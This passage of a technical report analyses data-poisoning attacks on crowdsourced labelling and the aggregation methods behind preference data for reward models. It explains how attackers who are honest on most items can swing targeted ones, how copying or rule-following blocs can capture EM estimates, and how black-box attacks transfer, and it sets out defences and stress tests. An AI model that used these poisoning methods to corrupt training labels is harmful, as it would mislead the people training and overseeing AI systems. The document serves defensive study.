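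*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* weakens the assumption differently, in an attack on numerical ratings. The attacker picks its target items and sees only some honest raters' answers to them. It estimates the consensus by repeatedly resampling those answers, then searches for false values within the range of the honest ones, so that the false values do not stand out.

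In the same work, one dataset had raters score the emotion in a text from −100 to 100. When attackers with full knowledge made up 10% of the raters, they changed the consensus on the target texts by an average squared distance of 93.69, so the typical change was about 10 points.

An attacker who cannot see other raters' labels can still lie only on the targets. Some of these lies will be on items that the attacker cannot swing, but they lower the attacker's weight only slightly if targets are a small part of the job.

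### Capping the weights

The most direct defense is to cap each rater's weight. The table repeats the example with several caps and adds an item on which the honest raters split 3 to 2. Each cell gives the total weight for the right label, then the total for the wrong one.

| Weights | Honest split 4–1 | Honest split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, no cap | 5.55 to 7.28 | 4.16 to 8.66 |
| Linear, $2p-1$ | 2.40 to 2.40 | 1.80 to 3.00 |
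| Log-odds, capped at 2 | 5.55 to 5.39 | 4.16 to 6.77 |
| Log-odds, capped at 1.39 | 5.55 to 4.16 | 4.16 to 5.55 |
| Equal votes | 4 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

The linear weight only manages a tie on the 4–1 split, and attackers with perfect records would win by 2.6 to 2.4. Li and Yu did not design it to stop attackers. For two labels, they bound the error rate by $e^{-t^2/2}$, where $t$ is proportional to

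$$\frac{\sum_i v_i(2p_i-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

and $v_i$ is the weight of rater $i$. Making one weight very large increases the denominator as well as the numerator, and the ratio is highest when every $v_i$ is proportional to $2p_i-1$. The bound assumes that a rater's accuracy is the same on every item, which is the assumption that the attackers violate.

None of the caps protects items on which the honest raters split 3–2, because the attackers and the two mistaken honest raters outnumber the other three. A cap can only undo the advantage that weighting gives attackers, and they would win these items by majority vote even without that advantage.

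The right cap depends on the other raters' weights. In a crowd where most raters have an accuracy of 0.6, a cap of 2 would let one attacker outvote four honest raters, whose combined weight is 1.62. But a lower cap wastes some of what a real expert knows. In the first section's example, with one rater at 0.95 and four at 0.6, a cap of 1 reduces the accuracy of the weighted vote from 95% to 93%, and a cap equal to the others' weight reduces it to 80%.

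For numerical ratings, *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* proposes a different limit. It divides an item's raters into groups, takes the weighted average in each group and uses the median of those averages, so a rater with a high weight can dominate only one group. Seven raters are too few for this to help much. If they form three groups and the two attackers fall into different ones, each attacker's weight of 2.94 exceeds the combined 2.77 of two honest raters, so the attackers control two of the three groups.

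A cap designed for recommender systems deals more directly with weight earned on easy items. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami process ratings in order and measure how far each one moves the prediction towards what the target user later says about the item. Raters earn influence when their ratings reduce the prediction error. A rater who repeats an opinion the system has already reached doesn't change the prediction, so they earn no influence.

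This method needs an answer that becomes known later to score against, and preference-labelling jobs usually lack one. It also limits the net damage a rater can do across all items, not the damage to any one item, so an attacker can still use the influence gained by improving some predictions to distort the items it targets.

### Estimating accuracy separately on contested items

If the attack works because the method pools accuracy over all items, the company could estimate accuracy separately for the items that matter. This stops the attack in the EM example. When run on the target items alone, EM estimates accuracy in the first round at 0.43 for the attackers and 0.54 for the honest raters, and it chooses the right label. In later rounds, the attackers' estimated accuracy falls towards 0, and EM starts to count their labels as evidence for the opposite answer.

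The defence depends on how accurate honest raters are on those items. As the first section explained, Dawid–Skene needs raters who are better than chance on average. The attackers' honest answers help meet this condition across the whole batch, but on the target items the attackers give no correct answers. If two of seven raters are attackers, the honest raters need an accuracy above 0.7 on those items. If attackers hold 10% of the accounts, as the marketing agency did, 0.56 is enough. Where honest raters fall below the required accuracy, separate estimation can make the attackers look more reliable than the honest raters.

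A second problem is that each rater in the painkiller job labels only about two of the 100 comparisons, and two labels give almost no information about a rater's accuracy. The company could widen the category to, say, 1,000 medical comparisons, so that each rater labels about 20. But the agency's accounts would then answer honestly on 18 of them and lie on two, which is the same 10% share of lies as in the EM example, where the attackers won.

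The category therefore has to match the attackers' targets closely and still contain enough labels per rater. Defining it by subject before the labels arrive is safer than selecting the items on which raters disagreed, because the attackers' votes affect which items those are. If the set of sensitive items is small, the company could also assign more of them to each rater.

### Modelling item difficulty

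Models of item difficulty seem to address the problem, since they recognise that an answer on an easy item reveals less about a rater. Whitehill and colleagues proposed the difficulty model from the first section, in which the log-odds of a right answer are $d_j s_i$, the item's easiness times the rater's skill. If both labels are equally common beforehand, the weighted vote on item $j$ becomes

$$\sum_i (2x_{ij}-1)\,d_j s_i \;=\; d_j\sum_i (2x_{ij}-1)\,s_i.$$

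The factor $d_j$ is the same for every rater on the item, so it cannot change which label wins. If the seven-rater item is hard, with $d_j=0.5$, the totals fall from 5.55 and 7.28 to 2.77 and 3.64. The model's confidence in the wrong label falls from 85% to 70%, but that label still wins.

Difficulty also affects how the model judges the attackers. A wrong answer pushes the estimate of a rater's ability down by

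$$\frac{d_j}{1+e^{-d_j s_i}}.$$

For a rater with $s_i=2.94$, the penalty for a mistake is 0.95 on an item with $d_j=1$ and 0.17 on a hard item with $d_j=0.25$. The penalty is smaller on hard items because good raters make mistakes on them too. This also benefits an attacker who targets contested items, so this kind of model can make the attack easier.

The model helps when raters are honest. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 1,000 images, half of them hard, and their method mislabelled 4.5%, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. It also stayed accurate when they added adversarial raters to the smile data. Those raters tended to give the opposite of the true label on every image, so the method inferred a negative ability for them and reversed their answers, but it would not do this for a rater who is honest on most items.

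*CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, uses a model of rater skill and item difficulty, partly because some raters might be adversarial. It covers 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers, one of whom cast 15,630. The final labels depend on the assumption that most annotators are not adversarial, and the model has no term for a rater who is adversarial only on certain images.

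*A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) allows much more variety. Each rater has a separate probability of being right on each item, with no formula linking these probabilities. The model requires only a single ranking of raters that holds for every item and a single ranking of items that holds for every rater. If rater A ranks above rater B, A must be at least as likely as B to be right on every item. Every rater must also be at least as likely to be right on an easier item as on a harder one.

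| | Ordinary items | Target items |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance of being right | 0.95 | 0 |
| Honest rater's chance of being right | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These two raters do not fit the model because the attacker ranks first on ordinary items and last on target items, so no single ranking of raters is correct. Most of the guarantees by Shah and colleagues also require every rater to do at least as well as chance on every item. They justify this by observing that crowd workers at worst tend to answer at random.

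One of their theorems allows adversarial raters, but it goes back to using a single accuracy for each rater. It requires, roughly, that raters with accuracy above one half outweigh those below it. An attacker with an overall accuracy of 0.855 would therefore help satisfy this condition.

Their main measure of error would also understate some of the damage. It multiplies each mistake by the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over the raters, where $p$ is the rater's chance of being right on that item, so that methods are penalized little for failing on items nobody can answer. A mistake counts for 0.81 if every rater has a 0.95 chance of being right, but only 0.04 if every rater has a 0.6 chance. This weighting is reasonable for comparing methods on honest data, but contested items are the ones an attacker can change most easily.

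### Running the test

Simulated adversaries in published tests often have the same accuracy on every item. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve raters, two of whom are adversaries who do worse than chance. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovers 88.2% of the labels and majority voting 81.2%. The result supports using Dawid–Skene against raters who are consistently wrong, but the simulation does not include adversaries who are honest on most items.

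To test whether trust earned on easy items can swing contested ones, the company can take a finished batch of labels, choose the target items and turn some real accounts into attackers. It changes these accounts' labels only on the target items, replacing them with the answer the attacker wants. It then reruns EM from the start, because reusing the weights from the honest run would leave out the rise in attackers' ratings when their lies succeed. Running the changed labels through majority voting and a version of EM with capped weights also shows how many of the changed answers are due to the weights. Target items should make up 1% of each attacker's work in one run and 10% in another, since that share determines how much lying lowers the attackers' ratings.

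The company should report results for the target items separately from the rest. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated attacks on the social network X's system for notes written and rated by users. In the simulations, raters acting together could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while leaving other notes largely unaffected.

A quicker check needs no simulated attackers. It divides the honest raters' lead on each target item by the largest weight the method allows. The result, rounded up, is the number of accounts with that weight needed to overturn the majority. A 4–1 split among raters at 0.8 has a lead of 4.16, and a rater at 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, so one account with a nearly perfect record could overturn it. If weights were capped at 2, it would take three accounts.

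## Testing whether a coordinated group can capture the estimate

Accounts that coordinate can gain weight by agreeing with one another, even if they are wrong on every item, whereas the attackers in the previous section gained weight by being right on most items.

Dawid–Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it treats agreement above chance as evidence that raters are tracking the true label. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) applies the same idea in a different weighted vote, which identifies skilled raters by "their tendency to agree with each other" so that a skilled minority can outvote a careless crowd. Accounts that copy one another also agree with each other, so they look the same as a skilled minority.

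### When copies fit the labels better than the truth does

Suppose $r$ honest raters and a bloc of $k$ accounts all label the same large set of items. The bloc's accounts give identical labels, which are 1 on half the items and independent of the true labels. The condition derived below is an original calculation from the one-coin model, not a published theorem.

EM searches for the accuracies that make the observed labels most probable. Two solutions compete here. In the honest solution, the hidden label is the truth and each bloc account has an accuracy of one half. The average log-probability of the labels on an item is then

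$$-H-k\ln 2,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the honest raters' labels taken together, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Honest raters who often agree have a low $H$. In the bloc's solution, the hidden label is whatever the bloc answered. Its accounts have an accuracy of 1, the honest raters have an accuracy of one half, and the average log-probability is

$$-\ln 2-r\ln 2.$$

The bloc's solution therefore fits better when

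$$(k-1)\ln 2 \;>\; r\ln 2-H.$$

The left side is the penalty for treating the $k$ copies as $k$ independent coin flips that happened to land the same way, and the right side is the penalty for treating the honest raters' agreement as a coincidence.

Three honest raters with an accuracy of 0.8 have an entropy of 1.91, so the right side is $2.08-1.91=0.17$. Two copies are enough to exceed this, since they give 0.69 on the left. For ten such raters, the right side is $6.93-5.65=1.28$, so two copies are too few, but three are enough because they give 1.39. The table shows the smallest bloc that fits better than the truth in other cases.

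| Accuracy of honest raters | 3 honest raters | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 54 |

Accurate honest raters make it harder for a bloc to capture the estimate because they agree with one another more. If they never made a mistake, the bloc would have to outnumber them. Preference comparisons are closer to the top row, since honest raters often disagree about which answer is better.

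### Where EM ends up

When most voters are honest, EM starts close to the truth if it starts from vote shares, so it can fail to reach the better-fitting solution. The next table shows EM's results when honest raters have an accuracy of 0.8 and there are very many items.

| Honest raters | Smallest bloc that fits better than the truth | Smallest bloc that captures EM from vote shares |
|---|---|---|
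| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |

With ten honest raters and four copies, EM estimates the copies' accuracy at 0.64 in the first round, 0.63 in the second and 0.54 in the third, and converges to the honest solution. With five copies, the estimates are 0.67, 0.74 and 0.78, and they keep rising to 1. The consensus then repeats the bloc's answers, which are right on half of the items. A majority vote of the same 15 accounts would be right on 84%.

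EM started from vote shares usually stays near the honest solution while honest raters dominate the vote, but in these examples a bloc needs only 33% to 40% of the accounts to capture the estimate. When honest raters never err, by contrast, a bloc needs an outright majority on each item to defeat both majority voting and EM.

Restarting EM from several starting values, as Raykar and colleagues suggest, makes the attack easier if the company keeps the result with the highest likelihood. With ten honest raters and three copies, EM reaches the correct solution from the ordinary start, but a restart that reaches the bloc's solution has a higher log-likelihood, by about 0.11 per item or 107 over 1,000 items. Gao and Zhou's check on average accuracy doesn't detect the error either, because the bloc's solution gives three raters an accuracy of 1 and ten an accuracy of 0.5, and the average of 0.62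 passes.

These figures apply when the same people label every item, as a small team of specialists might. In the company's job described earlier, each account labels 200 of 10,000 comparisons, and any two accounts have about three comparisons in common. Two or more of the marketing agency's 25 accounts would be among the five raters on only 8% of the comparisons, so copying is unlikely to capture the whole estimate.

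### A bloc that follows a rule

Unlike copying, following a rule doesn't require accounts to see each other's answers. If an organiser tells 25 people to prefer the longer answer, their labels will match whenever they rate the same item, and none of them needs to know who the others are.

Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and honest raters have an accuracy of 0.8 whichever answer is longer. They will then choose the longer answer 56% of the time. With three rule-followers and ten honest raters, repeating the likelihood calculation with these numbers gives an average log-probability of −7.55 for the solution in which "longer" is the truth and −7.67 for the honest one, so the "longer" solution still fits better.

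If EM converges to that solution, it selects the longer answer in every comparison and is right 60% of the time. The ten honest raters could have reached 98% by themselves. EM also ranks the honest raters by how often they choose the longer answer. A rater who chooses it 70% of the time gets an estimated accuracy of 0.7, while a rater who is right on every comparison gets 0.6 and less than half the weight. A reward model trained on this consensus would learn to score answers by length.

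The company can look for this by checking how well simple features, such as answer length, the number of bullet points and which answer appeared first, predict the consensus. A strong link doesn't prove an attack, because honest raters may like long answers too. But if the link is much stronger in the weighted consensus than in a plain majority vote, the weights are amplifying it.

### Testing for excess agreement

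If two raters err independently, they agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, so on two-label items their expected rate of agreement is

$$A_{ij}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Two raters who are each 80% accurate should agree on 68% of items. If one of them copies the other on half the items, they agree on 84%. Over 200 shared items, chance moves the agreement rate by only about 3 percentage points, so the copying is easy to see.

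The accuracies in this formula cannot come from the EM run under investigation. Once a bloc has captured the estimate, its accounts have an estimated accuracy of 1 and an expected agreement of 100%, so their observed agreement cannot exceed what is expected. The company should estimate accuracy from trusted labels, or from a consensus that leaves out every suspected account. Leaving out only the two accounts being compared isn't enough, because the rest of the bloc would still inflate their estimated accuracy.

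Agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence of coordination than agreement in general, since good raters often agree because they are both right. Two independent raters who are each 80% accurate are both wrong on 4% of items, but two raters with the same accuracy who always give identical answers are both wrong on 20%. This comparison needs trusted labels to show which answers are wrong.

Difficult items complicate both tests because they mislead many raters at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) controls for difficulty in an experiment where nine language models (LLM judges) rated 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another. One hundred people labelled each item, and their majority answer served as the truth. Kohli grouped the items by how much the people disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. Shuffling preserves each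 judge's error rate and the effect of difficulty but removes any other connection between judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached 0.39.

### Raters who admitted to colluding

Real data with known colluders are rare. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses data from an e-commerce company on 123 people who rated 20 products from 1 to 10. Afterwards, 36 of them admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven. Typically, one member rated the products and the others copied those ratings with small changes so they could collect the pay.

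The detector subtracts each product's average rating from people's ratings of it, then measures how similar two people's remaining ratings are. It flags a pair whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.85, where 1 means the two patterns are identical up to scale. It flagged 94.7% of the people who admitted colluding, and they made up 85.7% of everyone it flagged. Those rates imply that it also flagged about six people who had not admitted colluding, although some of them may have colluded and denied it.

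The colluders distorted the results even though they had no stake in them. Their copied ratings moved the average rating by 5.3% or more for at least half the products, and the largest shift was 17.9%. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues then counted each detected group as one rater, which reduced the typical shift to 0.7% and the largest to 2.9%.

This is good evidence that a simple test catches people who copy almost everything, but weaker evidence that it catches a bloc that coordinates only on particular items. If the agency's accounts behave independently except on the 1% of items they want to win, their overall agreement rises from 68% to 68.3%. Two accounts would both have to rate about 85,000 of the same items before that difference could be distinguished from chance.

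Agreement on the target items alone is more revealing, but the agency's 25 accounts rarely label the same target item. With five labels per comparison, the 100 painkiller comparisons yield only about ten pairs of agency labels on the same comparison. With 20 labels per comparison, they yield about 180. Extra labels therefore make a bloc easier to detect, as well as making contested items harder to flip, but detection requires that the company have some reason to examine those 25 accounts together, such as shared payment details.

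### Adding a copying variable to Dawid–Skene

A detector that runs before aggregation has to decide whether to keep or remove each account. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, instead put copying into the model. Each pair of raters has a probability $H_{ij}$ of colluding on an item, in which case they give the same label. Otherwise they answer independently, so

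$$P(x_{ij\text{ agree}})=H_{ij}+(1-H_{ij})A_{ij}.$$

Two raters with accuracy 0.8 who agree on 84% of items have $H_{ij}=0.5$. The method estimates the probabilities $H_{ij}$ together with the raters' accuracies, and a penalty pushes small values of $H_{ij}$ to exactly zero. When it infers the labels, it gives less weight to agreement that copying could explain. Because it models pairs, it can also represent a rater who colludes with different people on different items.

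Song and colleagues simulated ten raters who were right 70% of the time when working alone. Three or five of them colluded on half or all of the items, and the colluders ranged from honest to always wrong.

- When three colluders were as accurate as everyone else, one-coin Dawid–Skene did badly because it took them for experts. Majority voting did better.
- When five colluders submitted the same random label on every item, majority voting and ordinary Dawid–Skene were right about half the time. The copying model exceeded 80% when it had many items.
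- When five colluders gave the same wrong answer on every item, the copying model failed too. Five raters were always wrong and five were mostly right, and the labels alone could not show which group was which.

In the last case, the method started by assuming that most raters were honest, and it reached the wrong solution. Starting from the opposite assumption would have helped, but a requester would need outside knowledge to justify it. A few gold questions would also have exposed the group.

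Both studies above detected copying from ratings or labels alone, so copying is an exception to the claim in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) that collusion is impossible to detect without ground-truth labels. However, a requester who finds two groups that each agree internally still needs outside information to tell which one is honest.

### False alarms

Tests on real labels show how easily the copying model can mistake something else for collusion. One dataset has 39 raters who each identified the bird in 108 photographs, which makes 741 pairs. Nobody had reported any collusion in it. The number of pairs flagged depended on the model of an honest rater:

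| Model of an honest rater | Pairs flagged, of 741 |
|---|---|
| All raters have the same accuracy | 446 |
| One-coin | 305 |
| Two-parameter | 0 |

A model that assumes all raters are equally good underestimates how often two experts will agree, so it flags them as possible copiers. The two-parameter model can represent raters who share a tendency to confuse one bird with the other, and it left no excess agreement unexplained. It also produced the most accurate labels, at 88%. A requester who had used the simplest model and banned every flagged pair would have needlessly lost most of the team.

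Adding the copying variable can also reduce accuracy when raters share too few items. In a dataset where two raters shared about 16 items on average, it lowered the two-parameter model's accuracy from 72.3% to 64.5%. The company's raters overlap even less, sharing about three items.

Large pools also produce many false alarms because they contain so many pairs. The company's 250 accounts form 31,125 pairs, of which 300 lie within the agency's bloc. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs would flag about 308 of them. Even if it also caught every pair in the bloc, about half of the flagged pairs would be innocent.

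### Shared chatbots and shared training

Many honest raters and many lazy ones make correlated errors without any plan to influence the result. Raters with the same training may have learned the same mistake. Others may use a chatbot to do their work and so share its errors.

Using different chatbots wouldn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of model answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of judges,

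$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between errors. For these three models it comes to 1.4. This number measures how much independent information the votes contain. It doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be, and the three models together were right on 93% of the pairs.

By the same formula, the nine judges that Kohli tested were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators on the same items were equivalent to 5.8, so their errors were correlated too, but less strongly. Across three datasets, the panel's majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent judges. Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy recovered at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers, because better accuracy estimates can't correct for mistakes that the judges share.

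A model that includes dependence can recover more. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give every pair of judges a coupling, a number that describes how strongly their votes move together. In the fullest version, the coupling can differ between items whose true label is 1 and items whose true label is 0. The log-odds of a label then depend on pairs of votes as well as single ones:

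$$b_0+\sum_i a_i x_i+\sum_{i<l} b_{il}\,x_i x_l.$$

If two judges tend to say "1" together when the truth is 0, a negative $b_{il}$ reduces the value of their joint vote. With six LLM judges, this version had the highest accuracy on all three tasks.

| Task | Equal votes | Weights assuming independence | Pairwise couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
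| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also construct an example with three raters in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty about the wrong label, even though the method uses each rater's exact accuracy. But this experiment had six judges who labeled every one of 1,000 to 3,000 items, so the model had only 15 pairs of judges to estimate. A crowd of 250 raters who seldom label the same items doesn't provide enough data for the same model.

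A single average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues took 2,000 comparisons judged by ten open-weight LLM judges and reversed some of the reference labels. To simulate a subgroup that fails together, they chose comparisons where the judges most easily swayed by the order of the answers had supported the losing answer. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0, but the accuracy of labels supported by at least three quarters of the judges fell to 79%. A company that tracks only the average correlation could conclude that its raters were becoming more independent while a small group was misleading the majority.

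### Minorities that look like blocs

For a factual question, it makes sense to discount correlated errors whatever their cause. Ten raters who ask the same chatbot provide about as much evidence as the chatbot alone, and the company can weight their answers accordingly without accusing anyone.

When raters report preferences, they can agree without copying one another. If ten raters from the same religious community object to the same jokes, they will agree with one another and disagree with the majority. A copying model may treat them as one person with nine duplicates, but all ten hold the view, and a company that wants to know what its users prefer should count them all. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can flag people with very similar preferences. They expect the problem to shrink as raters judge more unrelated products, because real tastes rarely match on everything.

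A shared view should raise agreement mainly on the subjects it concerns, while copying also raises it on unrelated items, including careless mistakes. To tell the two apart, the company can give each flagged rater some new items that no one else in the group has seen, mixed with items they share. People with a real view should still express it on the new items, but copiers will have nothing to copy. This test doesn't catch accounts that follow a rule, which can look exactly like people with a view. In that case the company has to decide whose preferences it wants, and it can't decide that from the labels.

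Honest raters might also share a bias because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material could shift what raters prefer, and that people working under the same conditions could shift together. Quality checks based on agreement wouldn't remove this bias, because the affected raters would agree with each other. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but no data support it yet.

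### A test for capture

To find out how large a bloc its scheme can withstand, the company can take a finished batch and replace all the labels from some real accounts with those of a simulated bloc. In one version, the accounts all give the same label, drawn at random for each item. In another, they always choose the longer answer. The company then runs EM twice on the changed labels, starting first from vote shares and then from the bloc's answers, and records each run's final likelihood and consensus.

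It should repeat this with more and more accounts in the bloc. Once the bloc is large enough for the second run to get the higher likelihood, choosing the best of several restarts becomes dangerous. The ordinary method fails at the size where the first run also adopts the bloc's answers. If majority voting still works at that size, the reliability weights are responsible for the failure.

The company should also run its collusion detector on the original labels before planting any bloc. If the detector flags hundreds of pairs of raters, it is probably responding to shared training or shared opinions, and a real bloc would be hard to find among them. About 100 comparisons with trusted labels are enough to reveal whether random labels have completely captured the consensus, since it would then be right on only about 50 of them.

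## Comparing aggregation methods under attack

EM is one of many ways to turn raters' labels into a consensus, so a company that finds its version of EM easy to attack will want to know whether another method would do better. Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight methods under attack, using the product listings and tweets that Miao and colleagues also used.

The methods differ mainly in how they represent a rater. Majority voting treats all raters alike, while its variants MV-Soft and MV-Hard penalize raters involved in conflicts. PM and KOS estimate a single reliability for each rater, while Dawid–Skene and a related Bayesian method, BCC, estimate separate error rates for each true label. LAA-S is a neural network that takes in all the labels on an item and outputs a consensus label without explicitly estimating any rater's accuracy.

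The comparison used two kinds of attack on each dataset. In the simple attack, the false accounts follow a rule. In the optimised attack, an attacker with full knowledge searches for the answers that do the most damage to the method in use. Both attacks had an untargeted and a targeted version. The table lists the methods that kept the most accuracy.

| Attack | Most robust | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
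| Simple, untargeted | Dawid–Skene, then LAA-S | Most methods beat majority voting on the products, but no method clearly won on the tweets |
| Simple, targeted | LAA-S and MV-Soft | Dawid–Skene and BCC lost the most accuracy on target items |
| Optimised, untargeted | LAA-S by a small margin, then KOS | Every method lost accuracy quickly |
| Optimised, targeted | LAA-S | Dawid–Skene was vulnerable |

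LAA-S performed best overall, but it has no guarantee, and its overall accuracy under the simple targeted attack was lower than that of other methods. Tahmasebian and colleagues attribute its strong results to its many parameters, which they say act as an implicit model of reliability, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Strong against spam, weak on chosen items

In the simple untargeted attack, every false account gives the wrong answer on every item. Majority voting loses accuracy steadily as more of these accounts join. Dawid–Skene resists a small number of them because it estimates that they are usually wrong, but its accuracy falls to zero once they make up more than 40% to 50% of the accounts.

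The collapse resembles the label swap described in the first section. Honest raters in both datasets were right about 79% of the time, so if everyone labels equally many items, average accuracy falls below one half once more than 37% of accounts always lie. Beyond roughly that point, the average rater looks better than chance only in the solution with every label reversed.

In the simple targeted attack, the accounts lied on 20% of the product listings or 10% of the tweets and told the truth on the rest. Dawid–Skene and BCC kept high overall accuracy but did worst on the target items, since both estimate a rater's error rates from all items together. MV-Soft did much better because the attackers concentrated their lies on a few items, where its penalties could detect them.

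Overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined. This can happen even when every rater's vote counts equally. For example, suppose three honest raters, each right 79% of the time, label every item. Two attackers then join who are always right on ordinary items and always wrong on the 20% of items they target.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary items | 88.6% | 99.1% |
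| Accuracy on target items | 88.6% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 88.6% | 89.1% |

A company that looked only at the last row would think the new accounts had improved its labels.

Even if the attackers' honest answers add nothing, a targeted attack can lower overall accuracy by at most the targets' share of the items, which is one percentage point for the 100 painkiller comparisons in a batch of 10,000. Overall accuracy can also hide the damage after training. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a vehicle classifier trained on data in which 48 labels, 0.5% of the set, had been changed from "truck" to "car". The classifier then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The experiment altered the training labels directly, so it did not test how hard it is to get false labels past an aggregation method.

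Dawid–Skene and BCC began to recover when the attackers targeted a large enough share of the items, because lies then made up more of each account's record. A test that gives the attacker many targets can therefore make these two methods look safer than they are.

Tahmasebian and colleagues also report that, when there are few attackers, the simple targeted attack does more damage than the optimised one. The two results are not directly comparable, because they ran the optimised attack on only 1% of the product listings and 0.5% of the tweets. That 0.5% is five tweets, so each tweet whose label flips changes the accuracy on target items by 20 percentage points.

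### How much disguise helps an untargeted attacker

Disguising false accounts with some correct answers only weakens an attack on majority voting, because each correct answer is a vote for the right label. But a little disguise made the attack more damaging to methods that estimate reliability. A false account that always answers incorrectly is easy to identify, and Dawid–Skene reverses its answers, but one that sometimes answers correctly is harder to tell apart from a poor rater.

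An attacking account that disguises itself by telling the truth too often does less damage, because most of its answers are then right. The most damaging proportion of truthful answers varied with the method and the dataset. For every method, accuracy improved steadily once the accounts told the truth on more than 70% of items. A company that simulates only accounts that always lie will therefore underestimate the damage an untargeted attacker can do.

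Dawid–Skene and BCC estimated the disguised accounts' accuracy well at every level of disguise, while KOS became less accurate as disguise increased. Dawid–Skene and BCC were still vulnerable to targeted attacks, in which the false accounts really are accurate on most items.

### More labels per item

The tweets were harder to attack than the product listings, as in Miao and colleagues' experiments, but the two datasets differ in more than the number of labels. Tahmasebian and colleagues also varied the number of labels per item from 5 to 30 in synthetic data, with attackers making up 20% of the accounts. Accuracy was harder to reduce when items had more labels, which supports buying extra labels for sensitive comparisons. The company's five labels per comparison are at the bottom of that range.

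Varying the number of items each rater labeled between 100 and 400 made no significant difference. Paying for more raters per item would therefore have given more protection than paying for more labels from each rater.

### Attackers who do not know the method

Keeping an aggregation method secret may not stop an attacker from optimising against it. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an attack called SubPac, which prepares its labels using a known method as a substitute for the secret one. This can work because many aggregation methods have the same basic form. Each label adds some weight to each possible answer, and the answer with the largest total wins.

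SubPac also chooses which items the attackers' accounts label. It favours items on which honest raters disagree, where a few votes can change the result, and tries to keep the accounts' answers close to the existing consensus on other items.

Chen and colleagues used the tweets and product listings again, plus two sets of language questions with ten labels per item. One set is about which of two events came first, and the other is about whether one sentence follows from another. They prepared attacks against four substitutes (majority voting, weighted majority voting, the one-coin model and Dawid–Skene) and tried each attack on eight methods, six of which are shown in the table. Each figure is the share of correct consensus labels that became wrong under the most damaging of the four attacks.

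| Method | Order of events | Sentence pairs | Tweets | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38% | 33% | 16% | 54% |
| Li and Yu's weighted majority voting | 55% | 50% | 23% | 63% |
| One-coin model | 56% | 99% | 13% | 100% |
| Dawid–Skene, two-parameter | 27% | 72% | 14% | 93% |
| Whitehill and colleagues' difficulty model | 57% | 59% | 24% | 87% |
| KOS | 99% | 28% | 12% | 99% |

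No method was safest on every dataset. The one-coin model and KOS had the worst failures, each losing nearly every correct label on two of the datasets. Majority voting never lost more than 54% of its correct labels, but Dawid–Skene did better on the tweet and event-ordering datasets.

The success of the attacks depended heavily on the choice of substitute. Attacks prepared against majority voting or its weighted version flipped at most 6% of Dawid–Skene's correct labels on any dataset, while those prepared against the one-coin model or Dawid–Skene itself flipped up to 93%. Attacks prepared against these last two also transferred well to the other methods, with average success rates of 11% on the tweets, 26% on the order of events, 41% on the sentence pairs and 55% on the products. Keeping the aggregation method secret therefore offers little protection against an attacker who prepares on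 a standard model. A company that tested Dawid–Skene only with an attack prepared against majority voting might wrongly conclude that it was nearly immune.

Attackers made up 3% to 6% of the accounts in these experiments, but each labelled half of the items. On the product data, five attackers gave about 4,160 labels each, while the average honest rater gave 142. They supplied 45% of all labels, and on half of the items they could outvote the usual three honest raters by five to three. This outvoting alone explains most of majority voting's losses. Dawid–Skene lost far more, probably because its weights spread the damage from one item to others. A cap on labels per account would rule out this version of the attack.

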